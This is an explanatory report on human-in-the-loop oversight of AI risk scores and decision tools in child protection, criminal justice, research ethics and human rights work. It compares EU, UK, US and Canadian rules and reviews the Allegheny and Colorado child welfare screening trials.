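# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI in research ethics review, human rights monitoring, child welfare and criminal justice

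## What does keeping a human in the loop mean?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must make or approve a decision before it takes effect, even when an AI system has already scored, matched or summarised the case. Public bodies adopt such rules for decisions that can take a child from home or keep a defendant in jail. Professional groups also adopt them, including groups that review research on human subjects and groups that document human rights abuses. Both usually hope that the person will catch the AI system's mistakes and answer for the outcome.

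Most of the systems in this report are used as narrow AI, meaning AI built for one kind of task, such as comparing faces or summarizing a file. A general language model also counts as narrow AI here when an agency buys it inside a product that only drafts case notes. Many of the older tools produce a risk score, a number that estimates the likelihood of an outcome such as foster care placement or rearrest.

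Nearly all of these tools serve as decision support, meaning that the system informs or recommends and a person has the formal power to decide. That power can mean little in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2017 its officers used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, and the EDPS treats this as decision support turning into automated decision-making. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of that on its own, because officers who thought hard about every suspect would also agree often with a tool that was usually right.

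### In the loop, on the loop

A person in the loop must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. A person on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself, and can step in. People are off the loop if nobody monitors the system at all. For example, if a child abuse hotline uses software to rank incoming reports and keeps a human in the loop, only staff can close a report. With a human on the loop, the software closes the low-scoring reports while a supervisor watches the totals and reopens a case when something looks odd.

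Definitions of "in the loop" vary. In *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, each output passes through an in-the-loop reviewer, while an on-the-loop supervisor oversees the system's aggregate behaviour. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI add a "human-in-command" approach, which usually means that people determine how the system works at a high level. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price use a broader definition that includes anyone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. Their definition covers some people whom others would place on the loop. It also deliberately covers a clerk who rubber-stamps everything, because laws regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do the job.

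Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the loop metaphor. It is literally true of engineering systems in which information flows from sensors to an operator and instructions flow back to the machinery. A decision about bail or a child has no such return path. They argue that "human in the loop" now works much as "greenwashing" does, presenting a product in its best light while leaving the person's role vague. The phrase is too entrenched in policy to disappear, but Wilson and colleagues offer good questions to ask about the person's role, including what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening changes anything.

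*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to answer the last of these questions. It borrows from computability theory the idea of a machine that pauses to get an answer from an outside source, and treats the human as that source. It then distinguishes setups by whether the person's answer can change the range of possible results. In "trivial monitoring" it cannot, and the person can only let the process run or stop it. In "endpoint action" the person answers one real question at the end, and that answer becomes the output. In "involved interaction" the person and the machine take turns, and the person answers many real questions along the way. For example, a route planner uses trivial monitoring if it offers a driver one route to accept or refuse, endpoint action if it offers several to choose from, and involved interaction if it works through the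 whole trip with the driver, from the departure time onwards.

In public decisions, this distinction does not match the one between humans in the loop and humans on the loop. An official who must sign every case but can only approve or block what the software proposes is in the loop by most definitions, yet has no more power over the content of the decision than someone who monitors the software and can only stop it. Chiodo and colleagues argue that more exchange between person and machine makes a result easier to explain, because each question reveals a little of what the machine is doing, but also makes responsibility harder to assign.

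### Who the human is

AlgoSoc's *Designing a ‘fair’ human-in-the-loop* (2025), a workshop report from a Dutch research programme, points out that the person responsible for overseeing a decision-support system is typically its user. Few of these users were trained to inspect software.

In child protection the human is often a hotline screener, who takes reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decides, sometimes with a supervisor, whether the agency will investigate. In a criminal court it is the judge, for instance at the first hearing after an arrest. In a police force it may be an examiner who compares a photograph of an unknown suspect with the candidates that face recognition software returns. Research ethics committees, called institutional review boards in the United States, decide whether a study on people may go ahead. Individual members read and argue, but the group usually makes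 the decision. A human rights investigator checks testimony, documents and footage before an organisation publishes a finding of abuse.

These people differ in what they can check. The examiner has both photographs on the screen and can look again. The committee member and the investigator can go back to the original protocol or video if they have the time. A screener or judge with a risk score can ask whether the inputs are right and whether the tool has left out an important circumstance, but cannot check the prediction against the outcome, because the outcome has not happened yet.

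### What the person is there for

Policymakers rarely explain why they want a person in the process. Crootof and colleagues name nine possible reasons. They regard one, the interface role, as an edge case because the person only enters information or passes on the result, and may not be in the loop at all.

- Corrective: the person improves the system's decisions, by fixing plain errors, by adjusting a generally sound answer to an unusual case, or by countering a bias.
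- Resilience: the person acts as a backstop when the system breaks down, or shuts it off.
- Justificatory: the person gives reasons, so that those affected can accept the decision or contest it.
- Dignitary: the person's involvement shows respect for someone who would otherwise face a machine alone.
- Accountability: somebody is there to bear legal or moral responsibility.
- Stand-in: the person's presence serves as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.
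- Friction: the person slows things down.
- "Warm body": the post preserves a human job.

Most people have the corrective role in mind, and a case from Michigan shows its appeal. The state's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Among accusations that a person had reviewed, the error rate was lower, at 44%, so a process with a person in it can still be wrong nearly half the time. We cannot tell from these figures how much the reviewers helped, because the reviewed and unreviewed cases may have differed from the start.

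Some of the other roles have little to do with getting the answer right. The accountability role is legitimate when the person has the power, information, judgement and time to decide. Without those, the person can become what M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure and so protecting the system and the people who designed or bought it. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop today play the stand-in role.

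The roles conflict because they require different abilities and powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision needs insight into how the system reached it, but not the power to change it. Someone who is there to take the blame needs neither that insight nor that power. Someone who is there to add friction slows decisions, which matters when a screener is handling a report about a child who may be in danger that night.

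Dignity and accuracy are the hardest pair of goals to reconcile. A family under investigation may reasonably want a person to hear its side, and a kind, attentive caseworker can do that even if they are bad at noticing when a score is wrong. The best way to reduce errors might be to use a specialist who never meets the family, or a better algorithm. Crootof and colleagues doubt that an algorithm could predict reoffending better than a judge, but suggest that even if it could, dignity and the giving of reasons might still justify a central role for the judge in sentencing. Keeping the judge in that role would then mean accepting more errors for the sake of dignity and reasons.

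One reply is that the conflict is overstated. On a weaker version of the dignity argument, a human presence shows respect only if the person considers individual circumstances, listens to challenges, and changes the outcome when a challenge is good. On this view, a caseworker who listens warmly but can't change anything does little for the family's dignity. This reply reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because listening well to an objection and spotting an error that nobody has objected to are different skills. A rule that only says "a human must decide" doesn't specify which skill an agency should hire and train for.

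### How to tell whether the person helps

When the purpose is corrective, human review should lead to better decisions, but two biases get in the way. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, or to miss what the machine missed. A child welfare screener with this bias investigates whichever families the tool flags. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it fits what one already believes about a person or group. For example, a screener might accept high scores for families in a poor neighbourhood but dismiss equally high scores for families who resemble the screener's own. This screener would look careful and independent in a monthly report because they regularly override the tool.

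To find out what the person and the tool each contribute, an agency needs to compare how well people decide alone, how well the AI decides alone, and how well people decide with the AI. Comparing people with the AI to the AI alone shows what the person adds, and comparing them to people alone shows what the tool adds. An agency that measures only how its staff perform with the tool can't tell how much either one contributes.

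The comparison is difficult because some of the outcomes needed to judge a decision can't be observed. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have reoffended if released without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by randomly choosing the hearings in which the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation. In both groups of cases, researchers can observe false negatives, where someone is released without bail and then rearrested, but not false positives, where someone who would have done no harm is made to post bail. Random assignment makes the share of harmless defendants the same in both groups on average, and every harmless defendant is either released without bail or made to post it. So if the judge releases three more harmless people per hundred without bail when shown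 the recommendation, researchers can infer that unnecessary bail fell by three per hundred.

The AI-alone arm can be evaluated only roughly, because no algorithm decides any of these cases by itself. Ben-Michael and colleagues can compute what the algorithm would have decided, and from that they derive a range that must contain its performance relative to the judge. The range tends to be narrow when the judge and algorithm mostly agree.

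There remains the matter of how to add up two kinds of error that are not equally bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues score each way of deciding as

risk = share of false negatives + *ℓ* × share of false positives,

where a false negative costs 1 and *ℓ* is the relative cost of a false positive. With *ℓ* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary error rate. With any other value, the ordinary error rate can point the wrong way.

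In an invented example, a hotline receives 1,000 reports of child abuse, 100 of which concern children in danger. An AI tool flags 250 reports for investigation, and 70 of those flags are right. So 180 families face a needless investigation, and 30 children in danger go unflagged. The tool is right in 790 of the 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 79%.

Now suppose a reviewer cancels 50 of the 250 flags at random, without reading them. Since 28% of the flags are right, the reviewer spares about 36 families an unnecessary investigation but misses about 14 more children in danger. Accuracy rises to 81.2%.

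Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a child than to investigate a family needlessly. If missing a child is *r* times as bad, the reviewer helps only when 14*r* is less than 36, or *r* is below about 2.6. (In the formula above, *r* is 1/*ℓ*.) At *r* = 2, the reviewer does slightly more good than harm. At *r* = 10, which many people would consider more accurate, the total harm rises from the equivalent of 480 needless investigations to 584. Raw accuracy would even favour shutting the hotline, because a rule that flagged nobody would be right 90% of the time while missing every child in danger.

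The threshold of 2.6 has nothing to do with the reviewer. It is simply the ratio of wrong flags to right ones, 180 to 70, and random cancelling gives the same figure whether the reviewer strikes out five flags or two hundred. Skill would show up as a better ratio, and the share of flags cancelled reveals nothing about that:

| Who decides | Needless investigations | Children missed | Accuracy | Flags overridden |
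|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 180 | 30 | 79.0% | 0% |
| Reviewer cancels 50 flags at random | 144 | 44 | 81.2% | 20% |
| Reviewer cancels 50 wrong flags | 130 | 30 | 84.0% | 20% |
| Reviewer cancels 50 right flags | 180 | 80 | 74.0% | 20% |

Even with the excellent reviewer in the third row, 30 children are missed because their reports are among the 750 that the tool did not flag, which this reviewer never sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are.

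An override is a decision that departs from a recommendation the decision-maker has seen. The override rate alone does not show how good the oversight is. A rate of 20% fits all three reviewers in the table, and a rate near zero could come from a reviewer who has stopped reading or from a diligent one with a very good tool. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) asks auditors to look at correction rates alongside the reasons for each rejection and the time spent on reviews, and to read individual cases. At the hotline, that would mean opening the 50 cancelled files and finding out, as far as possible, what happened to the children.

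## What do the laws require of the human?

Few laws use the phrase "human in the loop". Some forbid decisions based "solely" on automated processing, while others call for a person's "involvement" or for staff who can "override" a system. These wordings differ widely on whether a person must act before the decision takes effect, whether that person may depart from the output, whether they must be competent to judge it, and who checks that the requirements are met.

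### EU data protection law

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or behaviour. The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke the right for it to apply.

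The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the whole decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A child protection agency would normally need authorisation by law, since a family under investigation has no contract with the agency and can hardly consent freely. Under any of the exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The GDPR therefore requires a human in the loop by default, but under an exception a human may become involved only after the decision, and only if the person asks.

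The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, rather than the GDPR, covers police, prosecutors and criminal courts when they handle data for criminal cases. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides at least a right to human intervention. The person's consent does not lift the prohibition. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion.

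Neither article describes what the human must do, or specifies whether a signature is enough to keep a decision from being "solely" automated. Joint guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, requires more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should look at all the relevant data.

### When a score counts as a decision

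In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the court ruled out another way of avoiding Article 22. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but would not reveal how it had weighted her data, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The court had to decide whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

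The court applied three tests: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On the third test, the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. Scoring is therefore an automated decision when the client receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to deal with the person.

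The court's main reason was that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender could not explain it because lenders generally don't know how it works.

Suppose a child abuse hotline in the EU buys risk scores from a company, and its screeners open an investigation almost every time the score is high. Under the court's reasoning, the company's scoring is probably an automated decision, even though a screener signs every case. The hotline and the company would then need a law that authorises the scoring. They would also have to address a recital, an explanatory passage in the GDPR's preamble, under which such a measure "should not concern a child". Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding on their own.

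The ruling's scope is less clear. The court did not define "strongly", and its concern about a gap is weaker when an agency builds its own tool and can explain it. The ruling interprets only the GDPR, but the wording of Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive is similar enough that a defendant could make the same argument about a police risk score.

The test also has a weakness, because it depends on how closely decisions follow the score. As with the Durham officers, close agreement does not show that staff have stopped thinking for themselves. One defence of the test is that a family needs an explanation of the score whether or not staff have.

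Article 22 may change because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, these would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft of the member states' compromise had dropped this change. The member states agreed their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they would next negotiate with the other EU institutions, so the original Article 22 remains in force for now.

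### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between providers and deployers. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a party that uses an AI system under its own authority. If a police force uses a risk tool sold by a software company, the company is the provider and the police force is the deployer.

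Article 14 is mostly about design. The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. All this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves the provider room to decide how much is enough. (Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for biometric identification.)

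Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act generally requires a person to approve each decision. Having only a supervisor on the loop could satisfy Article 14 but might still break Article 22 of the GDPR. But under Article 26, when police search recorded footage for a face, they may not rely solely on the match to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

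### Which uses are high-risk

Articles 14 and 26 cover only high-risk systems, and Annex III lists most of the uses that matter in these four fields.

| Use | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Police score a person's risk of offending or reoffending | Yes; the Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Police or prosecutors use AI to judge whether evidence is reliable | Yes |
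| Anyone uses face recognition to identify people remotely | Yes |
| A court uses AI to research facts and law, or to apply the law to a case | Yes |
| A judge sees a risk score at a detention hearing | Probably, under the entry on courts or the one on reoffending |
| A child protection agency scores reports of abuse | No entry names it |
| A research ethics committee uses AI to review a protocol | No |
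| A human rights group uses AI to search testimony or footage | No, unless the tool identifies people biometrically |

Child protection is surprisingly absent from the list, though at least three entries might cover it indirectly. One covers tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. That would include a tool that allocates family support, but the entry fits a screening score badly, because an investigation isn't a service that families apply for. Another covers systems that classify emergency calls, which might include some hotline calls but not a routine written report from a school.

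A third entry covers tools used by or for law enforcement authorities to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which would include child abuse. Osborne Clarke's text shows that the Act's definition of those authorities includes any body with public powers to prevent or investigate crime. A police child protection unit clearly qualifies. A social welfare agency qualifies only if national law gives it such powers, and its usual task is to protect the child, whether or not anyone has committed an offence. A welfare agency's score for deciding which families to investigate therefore appears to fall outside Annex III, even though the decision may lead to a child being removed from home. The GDPR would still apply.

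The other two omissions are easier to understand. A research ethics committee does not make decisions about an individual's liberty or benefits. Human rights groups are not police, although the software they use to check evidence would be high-risk if its provider intended it for prosecutors.

A system in an Annex III category can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A program that sorts court filings by date might qualify. A system that profiles people is never exempt, so most individual risk scores remain subject to the rules. The provider itself assesses whether its system is exempt. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the provider must still document that assessment and register the system, but the register entry requires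 less detail.

That amendment also postponed Articles 14 and 26, which now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027. If a police force begins using a risk tool before that date and nobody significantly changes its design, the force and the provider have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The same deadline applies to other systems intended for public authorities. A private body with a system it began using before December 2027 doesn't have to comply unless the system's design changes significantly.

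The amendment weakened a separate duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This matters most for systems outside the high-risk list, such as the welfare agency's screening score, because Article 26, which requires competent overseers, does not apply to them.

### How Virginia's rule changed

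Virginia's 2025 law on AI in criminal justice went through four versions in under three months. The first version, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), defined "human oversight" as review and approval by a "qualified human decision maker". It required this oversight before anyone used an AI recommendation to make or inform a decision on pretrial release, sentencing, probation or parole. The file had to contain the recommendation and the decision maker's reasons for accepting, modifying or rejecting it.

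Within days the House Committee for Courts of Justice proposed a substitute text for *House Bill No. 1642*. It dropped the requirements for a qualified reviewer and written reasons. Under the substitute, AI output could not be the "sole basis" for a decision, and a human had to make the final decision. The committee widened the rule to cover prosecution and adjudication but did not list sentencing.

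The Virginia General Assembly then passed a version that restored sentencing. The judge or other responsible official had to make the decision and could not base it solely on an AI recommendation. Defendants could raise any objection "permitted by law" to the use of a tool or its output. The bar on sole reliance resembles the limit Wisconsin's Supreme Court placed on the use of risk scores in sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

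Governor Glenn Youngkin sent the bill back with amendments. Both chambers accepted them on 2 April without a vote against, and the law took effect on 1 July (Plural Policy, 2025). The final text, *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025), still requires the responsible official to make the decision, but it replaces the ban on sole reliance with a rule that nobody may decide "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The Code of Virginia had the same wording in June 2026 (*Use of artificial intelligence-based tool*, 2025).

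The change shifts the test from the judge's reasons for a decision to whether a judge made it. Suppose a judge reads "high risk" on a screen, considers nothing else and orders detention. That would break the law as the legislature first passed it, but may well comply with the final version, since a human was involved and made the decision. A defence lawyer could argue that copying a screen is not really making a decision, but the final text gives little support for that argument. The earlier wording was also weak, because a judge could satisfy it by mentioning one other fact.

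Dropping the requirement for written reasons from the final law may matter more, because an auditor could have used those reasons to see how often a judge accepted high scores and on what grounds.

The amendments also narrowed the right to object. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025) describes them as removing the provision on challenges to the use of a tool, but the enacted text keeps a provision for recommendations and predictions only. A defendant can still contest the use of a particular score, but the statute no longer expressly mentions a challenge to the tool itself.

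None of this was obvious from descriptions of the law. The court reporters' association had approached the governor's office about the bill, and The JCR, a trade magazine for court reporters, announced the law in *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025). The words "human oversight" appeared only in the bill's first draft.

### Four kinds of US provision

*Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, August 2026) sorts American provisions into four classes. The essay covers both bills and enacted laws, most of them outside the four fields in this report.

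- Simple human review: a person has to be involved in some way. Virginia's law is an example. Kentucky's 2025 law on public agencies is looser still, since it makes human review depend on the risk or the type of use.
- Worker in command: the worker controls the tool and can reject or change its output. The federal Right to Override Act, a 2025 bill, would let healthcare workers override a clinical system when they judge this best for the patient.
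- Greater weight for the worker's own evaluation: the reviewer must gather independent evidence. A 2026 California bill, SB 947, would require this when employers use algorithmic recommendations to hire, promote or fire.
- Protected tasks: the law keeps some work away from AI altogether. A 2026 Illinois bill lists nursing tasks that AI could not perform, including patient assessment and triage.

At a child abuse hotline, a simple review rule would require a screener to confirm the software's score. A command rule would let the screener reject it. An independent evidence rule would make the screener read the report and the family's history and write down what they show. A protected task rule might forbid the software from closing any report.

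Of these, only the independent evidence rule directly changes what the screener knows. A right to override does little for a screener who has only the score. The right can also fail when managers discourage its use, which is why an early version of another California bill, on critical infrastructure, would have banned performance targets that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations. But gathering evidence takes time, and a hotline that must investigate every score before acting on it may lose much of the speed it bought the tool for.

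Khan, who writes mainly about workers, calls these provisions a hard-won victory against total automation but warns that the weakest can backfire. Under some bills, a business no longer has to disclose that it used AI to write a document if its staff have reviewed it, even if they only glanced at it.

### The UK, Canada and US federal agencies

According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, the UK has replaced Article 22, which it inherited from the EU, with Articles 22A to 22D, while the original still applies in the EU. Under the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) as amended, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The UK text does not define meaningful involvement, but anyone assessing it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The term usually means review by someone with the authority,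 competence, information and time to change the result.

The larger change is that the UK has dropped its general prohibition on fully automating significant decisions. An organisation may now automate many of these decisions if it tells the people affected and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If a decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, the organisation also needs either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contractual need or a legal basis. Child protection files nearly always contain health data, so a council could not easily automate its screening. Parallel rules in the Data Protection Act 2018 cover the police.

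UK ministers can also issue regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to decide whether a ten-second review counts.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in its 2025 version, bases the human's role on the stakes. It covers systems that replace or assist an official's judgement in administrative decisions. Departments use a questionnaire to place each system at one of four impact levels. At the lower two levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse, a human must make the final decision. Staff training requirements also rise with the level. The directive can apply to the federal prison service, but not to the criminal courts or the provincial agencies that handle most child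 protection.

US federal agencies follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. It applies strict rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Like the SCHUFA test, this definition depends on how much weight the output carries. Agencies had until April 2026 to put in place "suitable" human oversight, trained operators and, where appropriate, human review and appeal for people harmed by a decision. The memorandum does not require a person to approve every decision. It does not bind state courts or county hotlines, and separate federal regulations govern research ethics boards.

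### The rules compared

| Rule | Must a person act first? | May they depart from the output? | Must they be competent? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Implied | Only in guidance | Data protection authorities, courts |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Yes, unless a law allows otherwise | Implied | Not stated | Data protection authorities, courts |
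| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not in general | Yes | Yes | Providers, national authorities |
| Virginia | Yes | Implied | Not stated | Courts, if a defendant objects |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Often not; usually yes for sensitive data | Implied | Not stated | Data protection regulator, courts |
| Canada's directive | Yes, at the upper two levels | Implied | Training required | Departments, peer reviewers, Treasury Board |
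| US federal memorandum | Not for every decision | Not stated for each case | Training required | Agencies' own AI chiefs, budget office |

The AI Act does the most to ensure that a competent person can override the system, but it generally lets that person monitor the system without taking part in each decision. Virginia requires an official to take part in every decision but does not specify what the official must know. An agency in the EU may have to combine the GDPR, which puts a person in the loop, with the AI Act, which makes sure that the person can do the job. For the welfare agency's screening score, probably only the GDPR's requirement applies.

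Checking is the weakest part of all these rules. None of them expressly requires an agency to compare its staff's decisions with and without the tool. Ben Green, who surveyed such policies, disputes that people can oversee these tools at all. Under the AI Act, outside bodies have a role in assessing only the biometric systems listed in Annex III, so the provider of a reoffending score assesses its own product before sale. In the United States, an agency's chief AI officer can waive the federal requirements for a particular use but must report the waiver to the budget office.

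Elsewhere, much depends on the affected person complaining, and complaints are slow even when the person knows that a score exists. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 but left the German court to decide whether national law had authorised the scoring.

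## Do child protection workers make better decisions with a risk score?

Randomised trials in two American counties suggest that child protection workers make better decisions with a risk score, but neither is conclusive. In Colorado, children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the team discussing their case could see a score. Those teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, so something other than following the score seems to have improved their decisions. In Pennsylvania, showing supervisors a score led to more foster care placements among the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment.

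### From the hotline to a decision

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. A report usually starts with a call from someone like a teacher, a doctor or a relative. The hotline screener writes down the allegation, searches the county's records for the people involved, and runs the tool, which produces a risk score from 1 to 20. The screener and a supervisor then decide whether to send an investigator.

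The law requires an investigation of some reports, including those of bodily injury or sexual abuse. Staff may dismiss the others, which concern problems such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These discretionary reports made up 79% of the total in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

In Allegheny County, the software selects a default decision for high and low scores, according to the Department of Human Services' 2024 review of research on such tools. A score of 18 or more triggers a "high-risk protocol" if any child in the household is under 16. The screener then sees that label instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. A score of 12 or less triggers a "low-risk protocol" if every child is at least seven, and the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either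 default and regularly do.

When the tool was new, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with a high placement score, but not to investigate one with a low score. Both this rule and the later version keep a human in the loop, but they make disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing. In interviews for a 2022 study by Kawakami and colleagues, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

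Once the county decides to investigate, nobody else sees the score, including the family. The investigator and any later caseworkers have to judge the family on what they find, so the score cannot directly influence a recommendation to remove a child from home.

### What the score predicts

The Allegheny score estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because it meant a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) dates the new version to December 2018.

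Rhema Vaithianathan, of the Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California, led the work on the tool. Vaithianathan's centre later built similar tools for counties in Colorado. Many of the studies below have some connection to these two researchers.

The developers trained the first Allegheny model on nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 pieces of information available for each. These covered the household's demographics, earlier contact with child protection, public benefits, criminal records, and use of mental health and addiction services. The Colorado tools use a narrower set of inputs, and most of their predictive power comes from the household's history with child protection. They ignore the new allegation, so a child with no such history could get a low score even if the caller gives a clear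 account of sexual abuse.

Each of the scale's 20 scores covers 5% of children, so a score of 20 marks the 5% with the highest predicted risk, according to the Colorado trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. In that county, a child with a score of 1 had less than a 0.5% chance of being removed from home within two years. The chance was 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20. The Colorado model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above a randomly chosen child who was not about 76% of the time. This is the usual measure of such a model's accuracy, and random guessing would score 50%.

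A screener needs to know whether someone is likely to harm the child and whether an investigation would help. The score predicts removal, which an agency and a court decide, so it predicts harm only indirectly. It also does not estimate the benefit of an investigation. A child who scores 20 may gain little from another visit if the family already has a caseworker, whereas a first visit might protect a child who scores 6.

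### Fewer injuries in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested a risk score in a large Colorado county, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer County. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers reviewed the new reports. The teams could look up a score for about half of the households, chosen at random, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

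Using the tool was optional. After the team heard the allegation read out, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score, and the team discussed the case until everyone agreed. Meeting notes mention a score in at least 73% of cases where one was available. The county had used examples to train workers not to base decisions on the score alone.

To see whether decisions improved, Grimon and Mills tracked the children in statewide hospital records. This is the trial's main strength, because child protection records mostly show what the agency did, while a hospital admission doesn't depend on the agency's opinion of the family. The measure still misses harm that never leads to a hospital visit, and it includes ordinary accidents.

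There were about 17 injury admissions per 100 children when teams had no access to the score and about 13 when they did, a fall of 21%. The 2025 version of the paper reported a fall of 29%. The estimate is uncertain. If the tool made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time (*p* = 0.068), slightly above the usual 5% threshold.

A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit narrowly passed the threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, but the researchers had not planned to test that either. Access to the score had no detectable effect on removals or on later reports to the hotline. The trial was too small to reveal much about removals, but the lack of a clear change in later reports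 is weak evidence against the hospital findings.

Teams investigated about 30% of the children whether or not they had the tool, and they investigated children with high scores just as often. The improvement came from choosing differently among children with similar scores. When the teams had the score, the children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer worrying hospital visits. Investigators also found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score.

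Grimon and Mills think the score could improve even decisions that did not follow it, because it saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. When workers had access to the tool, their meeting notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely to include words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. This evidence is only suggestive, and the trial cannot rule out that a general reminder to think about family history would have worked as well as a score.

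Vaithianathan's centre, rather than either author, built the tool. The centre also ran the random assignment and supplied the scores. A coding error at the centre affected how some households were assigned, and the analysis adjusts for it. The developers did not have the hospital records, so their involvement is less likely to have shaped the main result.

### Would the score do better alone?

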